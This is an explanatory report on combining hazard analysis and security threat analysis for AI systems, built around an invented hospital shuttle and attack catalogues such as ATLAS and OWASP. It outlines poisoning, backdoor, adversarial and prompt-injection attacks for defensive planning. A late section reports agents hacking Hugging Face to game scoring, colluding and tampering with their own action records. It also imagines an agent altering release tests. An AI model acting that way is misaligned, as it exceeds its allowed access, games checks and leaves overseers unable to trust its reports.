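# Analysing safety hazards and security threats together in AI systems

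## Hazards, threats and the two professions that study them

Hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, examines how a system can cause harm, while security threat analysis examines how someone could attack it. The two developed as separate disciplines, and for a long time safety engineers could assume their machinery ran in a trusted environment, where parts wear out and people make mistakes but nobody is trying to cause an accident. Engineers should now always assume an adverse environment, according to *Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), a code of practice from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology. One reason is TRITON, malware that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre became aware of in December 2017. It targeted a make of industrial safety controller that is used around the world to prevent accidents.

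AI systems widen the problem because their learned components get their behaviour from data. An attacker can change that behaviour through the training data or the inputs, sometimes without breaking into any computer. Safety analysts therefore need to know about attacks, and security analysts need to know which failures hurt people.

### An invented shuttle

An invented example helps explain the basic terms. A small automated shuttle carries passengers around a hospital campus. A camera feeds a neural network that detects pedestrians, and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, feeds a separate obstacle check. Either can trigger the brakes, so the shuttle fails to brake for a person only if both miss that person. The maker buys some of its training images from an outside supplier and updates the vehicles' models over the air.

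A loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as an injured pedestrian or a shuttle service that stops running. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some surrounding conditions. For example, the shuttle moving towards a person without braking is a hazard because it will harm the person if they do not get out of the way. A threat is a way someone could deliberately cause harm through the system, for instance by making the shuttle drive at people.

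A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Here it might be that the maker trains on bought images without inspecting them. An attack path is the series of steps from first access to the intended effect. In this example, the attacker slips doctored images into the supplier's collection, the maker buys them and trains on them, and the maker's own update carries the resulting model to every shuttle. The attacker then waits for conditions in which the lidar misses too.

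Usage of the term "hazard" varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, which would include an attack.

### What the analysts produce

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They consider how a vehicle function can go wrong in particular driving situations, and rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could still avoid the harm. They then produce a list of hazards, each with a safety goal and an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest.

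The security counterpart, in ISO/SAE 21434, is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list what an attacker might target and the attack paths that lead there, then assess how feasible each path is and how bad the result would be. They use these assessments to rate each threat and decide what to do about it.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Engineers fill in a worksheet with the ways each part or function can fail, the causes and the consequences. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) describes the usual scoring, in which engineers rate each failure's severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, normally from 1 to 10, and rank the failures by the product of the three scores.

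A fault tree works down from an unwanted event, called the top event, to its causes. For the shuttle, the top event is "no braking for a pedestrian", and below it an "and" gate joins "camera network misses" to "lidar check misses". Engineers use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has one, which consists of both misses.

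System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control loops. Analysts diagram what each controller commands and what feedback it uses, then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard when given, withheld or mistimed. These can occur even when no component has failed. The shuttle's controller might withhold the brake command while a person is in its path, or brake hard while passengers are standing. The analysis produces a list of these commands, the scenarios that could lead to them and the constraints the design must meet.

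### Four attacks on learned components

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a long taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST. Four of them recur throughout the subject:

- An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, such as a printed jacket that keeps the shuttle's network from detecting its wearer.
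- Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves.
- A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present, for example a small square of white pixels in an image.
- Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. The shuttle's camera network takes no written instructions, but a language model that sorted the operator's maintenance emails would be exposed.

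Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that need no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. Qi, Huang and colleagues report in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that the US National Science Foundation, by contrast, excluded research on defending against adversaries from a grant programme on safe learning-enabled systems. Each boundary is reasonable for its purpose, but someone who worked only from the grant programme's scope would never look for the doctored images.

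### The same words in two senses

Safety and security engineers share a vocabulary but often mean different things by it. To a safety engineer, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, takes from the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, note that security engineers weigh many more factors, including the attacker's motivation, and find likelihood harder to estimate.

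Control Global's trade article *The clash of safety and security* says that security people assume an incident will happen eventually, so they set its probability at one. That is too simple for the car industry, where a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) grades attack paths by feasibility, although a feasibility grade is not a probability either. When a manager compares a "medium" from the safety team with a "medium" from the security team, the two ratings probably measure different things.

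The shuttle's safety team defines an incident as a collision or a near miss. The security team would count any breach, which in computing, Singhal explains, commonly means any entry into a state that the security policy forbids. If a thief copied the key that signs the shuttle's updates, the security team would record a serious incident, but the safety team would not, because every shuttle could still brake. California's law on frontier AI combines the two kinds of incident by counting certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls as "critical safety incidents".

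The word "integrity" causes more trouble, because both professions use it in formal terms. In safety, it is the I in ASIL and refers to how far people can depend on a safety function to work when they need it. In security, Qi and colleagues use it to mean that a system performs its function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the gap with checksums and message authentication codes. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver computes it again, and a mismatch reveals damage from noise on the line. An attacker, however, can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code also depends on a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot forge it. A safety engineer asked whether the shuttle's updates have integrity protection could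 honestly say yes even if they had only a checksum.

A safe state is a condition the system can retreat to when something goes wrong. For the shuttle, that normally means standing still. In *Safety and Cybersecurity*, a 2016 discussion on a mailing list for system safety specialists, one contributor distinguished static safe states, which some land transport has, from dynamic ones. A dynamic safe state depends on the operational system of the plant or vehicle continuing to work, as in a flying aircraft or a reactor that needs its cooling pumps. The contributor thought it rational to keep operational and safety systems apart and secure each separately when the safe state is static, but the separation seemed less useful when it is dynamic. A security engineer would add that a passer-by who forces the shuttle to stop is attacking it, even though the shuttle is then in its safe state.

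### Separate teams, schedules and evidence

These differences matter more because the two groups often work apart. Johnson and Kelly describe safety teams that are well established and fairly large, and security teams that are small, short of qualified people and often based elsewhere. A handful of security engineers cannot attend every meeting the safety team holds. According to the IET code, the two reporting lines may join only at a level so senior that nobody there has the technical competence, or the time for detail, to make the teams work together.

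Safety and security work also run on different schedules. Nigam and colleagues observe that projects tend to bring the two together very late, when few ways of resolving a conflict remain. Security work then continues faster than safety analysis can keep up. According to Johnson and Kelly, several major security patches can arrive in less time than it takes to redo a joint analysis.

Safety engineers have many established methods of verification, while security engineers, according to Nigam and colleagues, rely mostly on penetration testing, in which specialists attack the system with permission. These tests are expensive, and their results are specific to the system tested. A safety team can report a miss rate over many test drives and argue that it is low enough, but in research on attacks against AI, Qi and colleagues write, a single successful attack often largely discredits a defence.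 This difference arises because an attacker changes the assumptions of a hazard analysis.

Attitudes to disclosure may be the hardest difference to bridge. Safety engineers value openness, and certification requires them to argue openly that the system is safe. Johnson and Kelly point out that such an argument can show an attacker the system's weaknesses. Security engineers regard withholding information as a legitimate control. Qi and colleagues describe the same split in nuclear diplomacy, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security ones because security details could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators also had to specify whether they meant safety or security, since Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both.

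### How a hazard falls between the teams

Suppose the invented shuttle maker has a competent safety team and a competent security team.

The safety team gives the hazard "no braking for a pedestrian" a high ASIL. In its FMEA, the team lists glare, dirt and unusual clothing as reasons the camera network may miss people. It measures a low miss rate on test images, some of which come from the same supplier as the training images. The lidar check has different weaknesses, so the team concludes that the camera and lidar will rarely miss the same person.

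The security team encrypts the vehicle's radio link, signs its updates and locks down its maintenance port. It does not list the bought images as something to protect, because they contain no secrets and arrive under an ordinary purchase contract.

An attacker has planted images in the supplier's collection that train the network to ignore anyone carrying a certain yellow bag. The maker trains the network on these images, tests it, signs it and sends it out. Months later, somebody carries such a bag across the road in heavy spray, which makes the lidar perform badly, and the shuttle does not brake.

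Neither team made a mistake by its own standards. The security team saw no tampering with the update because the signature was valid. The test results were good because no test image contained the bag. Both teams' documents should have included the possibility of a correctly signed model trained on doctored images, but neither did. The security team did not know that a camera miss could be fatal when combined with a second condition, and the safety team did not know that someone could cause camera misses deliberately.

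### What "AI safety" and "AI security" mean

Researchers disagree about what the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" mean. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, calling an AI system safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes and secure if it withstands intentional attacks. By these definitions, an autonomous vehicle can be safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical system can be well protected against data theft but unsafe because of its biases.

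The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines safety more broadly and security more narrowly. A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It is secure if it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. By these definitions, the yellow bag is a failure of both safety and security. Talking a chatbot into helping with a crime exposes a safety problem. Lin and colleagues would class it as a security problem if the person did it through deliberate exploitation.

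Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety work usually aims to prevent the system from harming the world, and security work to protect the system from malicious outsiders. They use this distinction to explain an ongoing dispute over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Critics say that the bomb-making advice from a jailbroken model is too naive to be dangerous. From a security point of view, the restriction is a property of the system, and its failure matters whether or not a particular answer could hurt anyone.

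Singhal goes further and argues that much of what AI companies call safety is really security. Singhal defines safety in terms of the risk that society tolerates across a whole deployed system, and security as enforcing an owner's policy, often around a single component. Company frameworks that check whether a model stays within its developer's limits therefore count as security. Singhal also cites the British government's 2025 decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The argument helps clarify who decides what is acceptable, but it stretches "security" to cover a model that escapes its developer's controls without a human attacker. Singhal presents these contrasts as analytical tools, not fixed borders between disciplines.

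Division by intent is probably the most practical for joint analysis because it classifies only the causes of a hazard. The shuttle that does not brake is the same hazard whether glare or a saboteur caused the failure. Intent is not always clear, however. Qi and colleagues cite users who feed hostile inputs to a system out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. An analyst who cannot classify such a cause should still record it. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that risk management has to include both safety and security objectives explicitly, whatever definitions people prefer, because a policymaker who understands "safety" in the narrow sense may overlook security.

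### One analysis or two

A project can combine safety and security analysis or run them in parallel. In a unified analysis, one group considers faults and attacks together in a single worksheet or model. In a parallel arrangement, the safety and security teams keep their own methods and exchange results at fixed points.

A unified analysis has the advantage that safety and security practitioners hear each other's assumptions as they make them. Johnson and Kelly acknowledge this advantage in SAHARA, a joint brainstorming method in which both groups use shared terms. Early contact also saves work. Nigam and colleagues note that security engineers can use the hazards found by safety engineers to decide which attacks to examine first, and that a message authentication code makes a separate checksum unnecessary. In the shuttle case, one participant who knew about poisoning might have been enough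 to identify the threat.

Such a person has to exist, though, and workshops of this kind take a lot of time. Johnson and Kelly object that unified methods assume everybody present is competent in both fields, and they warn that a specialist who judges the other field alone tends to be overconfident. They reject a single scale for safety and security risk because it loses too much information about uncertainty. They also report that no unified method had been widely adopted by 2019. Nigam and colleagues have similar doubts about putting everything into one general model, since security engineers will not become experts in fault trees and safety engineers will not become experts in attacks.

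When safety and security teams work in parallel, security findings never reach the safety argument if the safety team hands over its results once and hears nothing back. Nigam and colleagues therefore propose passing results back and forth until the risk is acceptable, and they show how a security result could change confidence in a safety argument. They divide that confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and give the security assessment a weight *w*. If nobody has done a security assessment, belief and disbelief are each divided by 1 + *w*, and uncertainty rises to keep the total at 1. With *w* = 2, an argument that starts at 0.70 belief, 0.20 disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty drops to 0.23 belief, with uncertainty at 0.70. A favourable assessment would raise belief to 0.90. The weight is a matter of judgement, so the figures indicate the direction of the change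 but do not measure its size.

The fullest case for parallel work is Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework. They call the approach independent co-assurance: separate teams, separate processes, and synchronisation points at which the teams must share information about risk. To give the teams common ground, Johnson and Kelly take a set of principles for assuring software safety and restate them for security. Engineers must

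1. define security requirements that address the software's contribution to vulnerabilities in the system
2. preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail
3. satisfy them
4. identify and mitigate vulnerabilities that the software's own behaviour introduces.

A further principle, which they number "4+1", ties the confidence required to how much the software contributes to system risk.

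Both teams then use the same outline for their arguments, so each can find the claims in the other's argument that affect its own. The framework stores these claims and their evidence as linked models, so that when a vulnerability record changes, the hazard records connected to it change too. For the shuttle, a record saying "supplier's images not inspected" would connect to "camera network misses" and from there to the braking hazard. The framework also includes steps for restricting what the teams share, which partly addresses the security team's worry about disclosure.

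Johnson and Kelly offer this as a candidate solution with expected benefits, and they report no trial on a real project. Their evidence on staffing counts against both joint and separate work, since a company with two security engineers cannot spare them for long joint workshops but may also struggle to run a complete separate security assurance. The IET takes a similar position. It does not call for complete integration, but asks for coherent and balanced treatment within systems engineering, with the business making a conscious decision where goals conflict. Somebody must still draw the links, because a change in one team's records can reach the other team only through a connection that someone has already made. At the shuttle company, nobody had connected the image supplier to the brakes.

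## How an attacker changes the assumptions of a hazard analysis

When safety engineers add attackers to an existing analysis, the list of hazards may stay the same. A shuttle that fails to brake for a pedestrian is as dangerous as before. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) makes this point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and adds that the judgement of how likely a hazard is to cause an accident may change. That judgement depends on several assumptions about how causes behave, and an attacker can make each of them false.

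Qi and colleagues compare safety and security by what each field protects, which threats it considers, how it frames problems, and how governments and courts handle it. The difference in framing matters most to a hazard analyst, because safety work estimates the probability of accidents, while security work prepares for the worst an opponent could do.

### Causes occur at stable rates

Engineers take many failure rates from past records. A valve that stuck twice in a million operations last year will probably stick about as often this year, because studying it doesn't change how it wears. Digital technology does not generally fail like this, especially when an adversary is involved, according to *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI. Many of its faults are systematic, meaning that they are introduced during development and recur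 whenever the same conditions arise. An attacker who discovers those conditions can recreate them at will.

For deliberate causes, analysts need to replace the failure rate with an account of who could cause the hazard, what access and knowledge they would need, and what they would gain.

### Separate channels fail independently

A calculation for the shuttle, with invented figures, shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1 pedestrian encounter in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is

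1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million.

Now suppose that someone attacks 1 encounter in 100,000, and that an attack defeats both channels with probability 0.3. Attacks then add

1/100,000 × 0.3 = 3 in a million.

The total is about 4 in a million. Attacks affect a tiny share of encounters but cause three-quarters of the failures to brake.

The usual safety improvements do little about this. Halving the camera's ordinary miss rate lowers the total only to about 3.5 in a million. A third independent sensor with the same miss rate would cut the accidental part to 1 in a billion, but the 3 in a million would remain unless the attack had to defeat the third sensor too. Engineers can multiply the camera and lidar miss rates only if the two sensors fail independently, and an attacker is a common cause of failure in both.

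Experiments suggest that a single object can defeat both a camera and a lidar. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used optimisation to reshape ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that driving software would not detect them with either sensor. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes. When the researchers 3D-printed the objects, a real lidar failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames, and the attack succeeded 85–90% of the time in a miniature test with both sensors. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

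The results show that someone can attack both sensors at once. They do not give a figure for the shuttle, because these attackers knew exactly how the perception software worked, and that software used neural networks for both sensors. The shuttle's separate lidar check might be harder to fool.

In some designs, the attacker needs to defeat only one channel. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five algorithms that combine camera and radar data, disturbing one sensor at a time. Disturbing the camera images badly degraded the combined result, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar did much less harm, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the algorithms' heavy dependence on the camera. The shuttle is less vulnerable in this respect because either of its channels can trigger the brakes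 alone.

Channels can also share a weakness away from the road. Menon and Vidalis point out that a security breach may remove the separation between safety-critical code and other code. If the shuttle's camera and lidar software both arrive through the same update service, an attacker who steals the signing key can change both. Analysts should look for anything the channels share that one attacker could reach, such as a supplier, an update server or a technician's laptop, rather than assume the channels are independent.

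### Rare conditions stay rare

In the yellow bag example, the shuttle fails only when someone carries the bag in heavy spray. If heavy spray occurs in 1% of journeys, a safety engineer will reasonably treat the risk as 100 times lower. But an attacker can wait for a wet day. Qi and colleagues write that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million might be "100% exploited" by an attacker who controls it.

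Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate the same idea with an attacker's patience. Suppose an attacker acts only on days when the chance of success is at least *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* close to 1, and so attacks less often but succeeds more often. The success rate therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which no test of the shuttle can measure.

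An attacker can also turn a protective action into a hazard by choosing when it happens. University of York guidance on a vehicle with a lidar-triggered emergency brake notes that an attacker could use falsified data to apply the brake at a chosen moment, such as in the middle of a junction. The analyst should therefore assess each failure in the worst conditions that an attacker could create or wait for.

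### The operator can recover

A HARA rates a risk lower if people can avoid harm once something goes wrong, which assumes that they can tell what is happening. According to BSI, designers often expect an operator to recognise an attack promptly and unambiguously, but this rarely happens. Faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms, and an intruder may stay hidden until an attack would do the most damage.

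Suppose a remote operator supervises the shuttles and takes over if one behaves oddly. An attacker who can alter the video feed or block the stop command removes that protection. If an attacker disables ten shuttles at once, the operator can rescue only one or two. The analysis should count recovery as a protection only where the attacker cannot reach the means of noticing and responding. BSI advises operators to respond without waiting for a diagnosis, and to consider fault, failure and malicious action in parallel.

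### Past data predict the future, and a fixed hazard stays fixed

A million test encounters without a failure are good evidence about ordinary pedestrians on similar roads, but poor evidence about an attacker who has not yet started or who has watched the tests. Qi and colleagues accept that probabilistic models of accidents usually work, given enough data and apart from occasional surprises, but they consider past records much less useful for predicting attacks because attackers keep changing their methods. Analysts therefore need to supplement test data with deliberate attempts to make the system fail and with news of attacks on similar systems.

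The same difficulty affects hazards that the team has already dealt with. Engineers can retrain the network to recognise people with yellow bags, but whoever planted the original images can then choose another signal. Glare that confuses the camera does not adapt in this way when engineers fit a better lens hood. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, and that this may affect how long equipment can stay in service. When the team closes a hazard, the record should therefore include what would reopen it, such as a newly published attack or a change of image supplier.

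### Why an attack rate is not an ordinary probability

Unlike the sensors' miss rates, the rate of 1 attack in 100,000 encounters depends on how attackers respond to the design. If the maker improves the lidar, the camera's miss rate stays the same, but the attack rate may fall because attackers give up, or rise because they turn from the lidar to the image supplier. Brown and Cox show that an estimate can also become wrong because the attacker reads it. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking, the attacker may avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, which reduces the probability of those two attacks to zero.

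Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can also learn things that defenders do not know. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000. The attacker picks whichever plan looks more likely to work, but may first be able to find out for certain whether a plan would succeed. Their figures give these expected deaths:

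| Defence | Attacker cannot investigate | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work. A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and protects B, which is the right choice only in the first column. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that means protecting both lightly, which limits the expected loss to at most 144,000. The US National Academies made a related criticism of the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which modelled terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events.

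Worst-case reasoning has its own weakness, since an attacker with unlimited resources can defeat every sensor and cut the brake lines as well. Analysts therefore have to limit what they assume an attacker can do, which again requires them to judge what is likely. Qi and colleagues also warn that a team preoccupied with determined attackers may neglect cheap measures that would prevent accidents even though such attackers could bypass them. They recommend assessing a measure separately against accidents and against attacks.

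For the shuttle, this means reporting the 1-in-a-million chance of an accidental double miss and the 0.3 chance of failure if attacked separately, rather than combining them into one total. The team can then work out how common attacks would have to be to matter. With these figures, attacks would cause as many failures as accidents if they occurred in about 1 in 300,000 encounters, or once a year for a fleet that meets 300,000 pedestrians a year. The security team can discuss whether one attack a year is credible even if it cannot defend a precise rate. Practice is still unsettled. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* has published guidance on aligning the two teams' work but is still developing guidance on evaluating risk where safety and security meet.

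### Malice, misuse and AI agents

Malicious attackers want the harm to happen, or at least accept it to get something else they want. They include insiders, such as an employee who has authorised access to the shuttle's training data and deliberately corrupts it.

Legitimate users can break a restriction without meaning any harm. If the shuttle brakes too often for no reason, an attendant might tape over a sensor to keep to the timetable. BSI tells analysts to look for system behaviour, such as excessive alarms, that tempts people to improvise changes. It also gives the example of a technician who attaches a wireless adapter for an update, gets called away and leaves it in place by mistake, giving an attacker a way in. Misuse of this kind is often easier to predict than malice because an inconvenience tends to provoke it, so reducing false braking may do more good than forbidding attendants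 to tape over sensors.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by acting on computers, can also break through restrictions without an outside attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given exercises that were impossible to solve and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task.

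Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though some tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, so the details of the agents' motives are less certain than the attack itself.

For a hazard analyst, this behaviour resembles an attack more than a fault. The agents kept trying for days and adapted to the defences they expected. They spent much of their effort getting round a check that they believed the scorer performed but that OpenAI had not implemented. They also did not act independently. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in, which is a bad sign for any design that relies on one copy of a model to restrain another. An analyst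 could not have counted on the operator to step in either, because OpenAI was not aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Suppose the shuttle maker gave an AI agent the job of getting each new camera model through a release test. If the agent changed the test images instead of improving the model, every vehicle would receive an unsafe model with a valid signature. A threat analysis that lists only hostile people and a failure worksheet that lists only breakdowns would both miss this cause. The analysts should therefore list the agent as a possible source of actions that look deliberate, and ask what it can access and what its task rewards.

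### Does intent matter to the analyst?

Proponents of STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to causes that an attacker brings about, argue that analysts pay too much attention to intent. Accidents and attacks cause losses through the same flaws in a system's design, and investigators may never learn which one occurred. A system also has far fewer vulnerabilities than possible attackers, so controlling the vulnerabilities protects it even against attackers nobody anticipated. For the shuttle, a rule that it slows to walking pace in heavy spray reduces the harm whether the camera misses someone because of glare or poisoned training images.

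This is persuasive for the early part of an analysis, when the team lists losses, hazards and unsafe control actions. The proponents bring in deliberate actions later, when they work out what could cause each unsafe command. Intent matters at that point because it links failures that would otherwise be independent, makes a cause persist after the first fix, and affects which controls will work. Brown and Cox note that deterrence has no role in risk assessment for safety systems but is important in security. The threat of prosecution may stop a vandal, but it has no effect on glare or, as far as anyone knows, on an AI agent.

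Intent can matter again after an accident, when a court decides who is responsible. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States a company that built no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm, while one that followed best practice might not be if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. They caution that the law is unsettled, partly because the industry has no agreed best practice for resisting such attacks.

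## Finding hazards with catalogues of attacks on machine learning

To include attackers in a hazard analysis, an analyst has to know what they can do. Few brake engineers would think of doctored training images on their own. Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on machine learning, and a team can go through one entry by entry, much as an FMEA team goes through the known ways a valve can fail.

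### What the catalogues contain

The largest catalogue is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues at different stages, and techniques for achieving them. Fourteen tactics, such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact, correspond to ones in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers access ranging from using a product that contains the model to knowing the model's internals completely. "AI attack staging" covers preparation, such as poisoning the model or training a substitute model to practise on.

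MITRE tags the techniques in ATLAS by the type of system they apply to, such as predictive or generative AI, and grades their maturity. The lowest grade, "Feasible", means the technique has worked in a research setting, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Demonstrated" and "Realized" rank above it. In September 2025 the catalogue held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now issues a release every month, so analysts should record which release they used.

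The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by what the attacker violates. Its index has one part for predictive AI, the category that covers the shuttle's camera network, and another for generative AI. Both parts have headings for availability, integrity, privacy and supply chain, and the generative part also has one for misuse. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. An attack can appear under more than one heading. Indirect prompt injection, which arrives through material the model reads, appears under three because it can stop a system working, corrupt its output or leak its data.

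OWASP, an open community for software security, publishes two shorter lists. It released the current list for language-model applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a companion list for AI agents. The table follows the order of the first list as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

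| No. | Language-model applications | Agents |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
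| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Exploitation of human trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The shuttle's driving software contains no language model, so most of these entries do not apply to it directly. The agent list is relevant if the maker uses agents in development. Its "Rogue agents" entry covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, which would include tampering with a release test.

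In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) start from the design instead of the attacker. They divide a generic system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. They list 78 risks, most of them under a particular component. Some risks can arise without an attacker, such as overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does badly on new data. Overfitting is an engineering mistake, but it also makes the model easier to attack.

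That mixture suits a joint team, but it makes the list awkward to work through. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* objects that some entries overlap, such as "data confidentiality" and "storage", and that some describe attackers' actions while others describe effects, such as legal trouble. On this view, the list is more useful as a reference than as a checklist.

### STRIDE and STRIDE-AI

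STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, provides six types of threat instead of a list of attacks: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove who did it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Analysts draw a diagram of how data flow through the system and ask which types apply to each element.

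How a team draws the system diagram affects which threats it finds. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a remote patient-monitoring system. Some earlier studies had drawn the trained model as an external entity, to which STRIDE applies only spoofing and repudiation. Jaal and Bahsi drew the hospital's model storage as a data store, which adds tampering and information disclosure. They assumed that any element that exchanges nothing across a security boundary is secure, and left it out of the analysis. Under that rule, a shuttle team that drew its image supplier inside the boundary could miss the threat of poisoned images.

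STRIDE-AI joins STRIDE to FMEA, as the combined worksheet FMVEA does. The team takes an asset, such as a training set or a model, and writes down what it is for, what it needs from other assets and how it could fail. The team then asks which threats could cause each failure. The severity of the failure can serve as a minimum for the severity of the threat, so the security record includes a safety judgement. Jaal and Bahsi object that the method does not make clear how the threats relate to the diagram, and that FMEA is hard for security staff who do not know safety concepts. The second objection matters less if safety engineers take part in the analysis.

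### From an entry to a hazard

A catalogue entry describes something an attacker does, so the team has to work out whether it could hurt anyone. It helps to begin by matching the system to BIML's nine components and then adding everything they omit. For the shuttle, that means the lidar check, the brake controller, the update service and the remote operator. The team then repeats four steps:

1. Take an entry and find every part of the system that it touches.
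2. State the wrong output or command that would result, including one that comes late or not at all.
3. Trace that output or command to a hazard, and note what else has to go wrong.
4. If the entry leads nowhere, record the reason for setting it aside and what would reopen it.

MITRE's tags can shorten the work, because a technique that applies only to generative AI cannot affect the camera network. The maturity grades are a poor reason for dropping an entry, because they show how far other people have taken an attack, and the shuttle's attacker may be the first to use it in earnest.

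The next table applies the steps to five entries. Backdoor poisoning, energy-latency attacks (inputs that make a model use more time or power) and model extraction come from the index by Vassilev and colleagues. Prompt injection comes from the OWASP list, and physical countermeasures come from ATLAS. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures* defines these as including decoys, laser pointers that disrupt sensors, and patterns printed on T-shirts.

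| Entry | Part touched | Wrong output or command | Hazard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor poisoning | Bought training images | Network misses anyone carrying the chosen signal | No braking for a pedestrian, if the lidar also misses | Keep |
| Physical countermeasures | Camera and lidar | Person missed, or decoy taken for a person | No braking for a pedestrian, or hard braking while passengers stand | Keep under both hazards |
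| Energy-latency attack | Computer running the network | Detection arrives late | Late braking, if the lidar also misses | Keep, and measure the longest delay |
| Model extraction | Camera network | None | None directly | Keep, and link to physical countermeasures |
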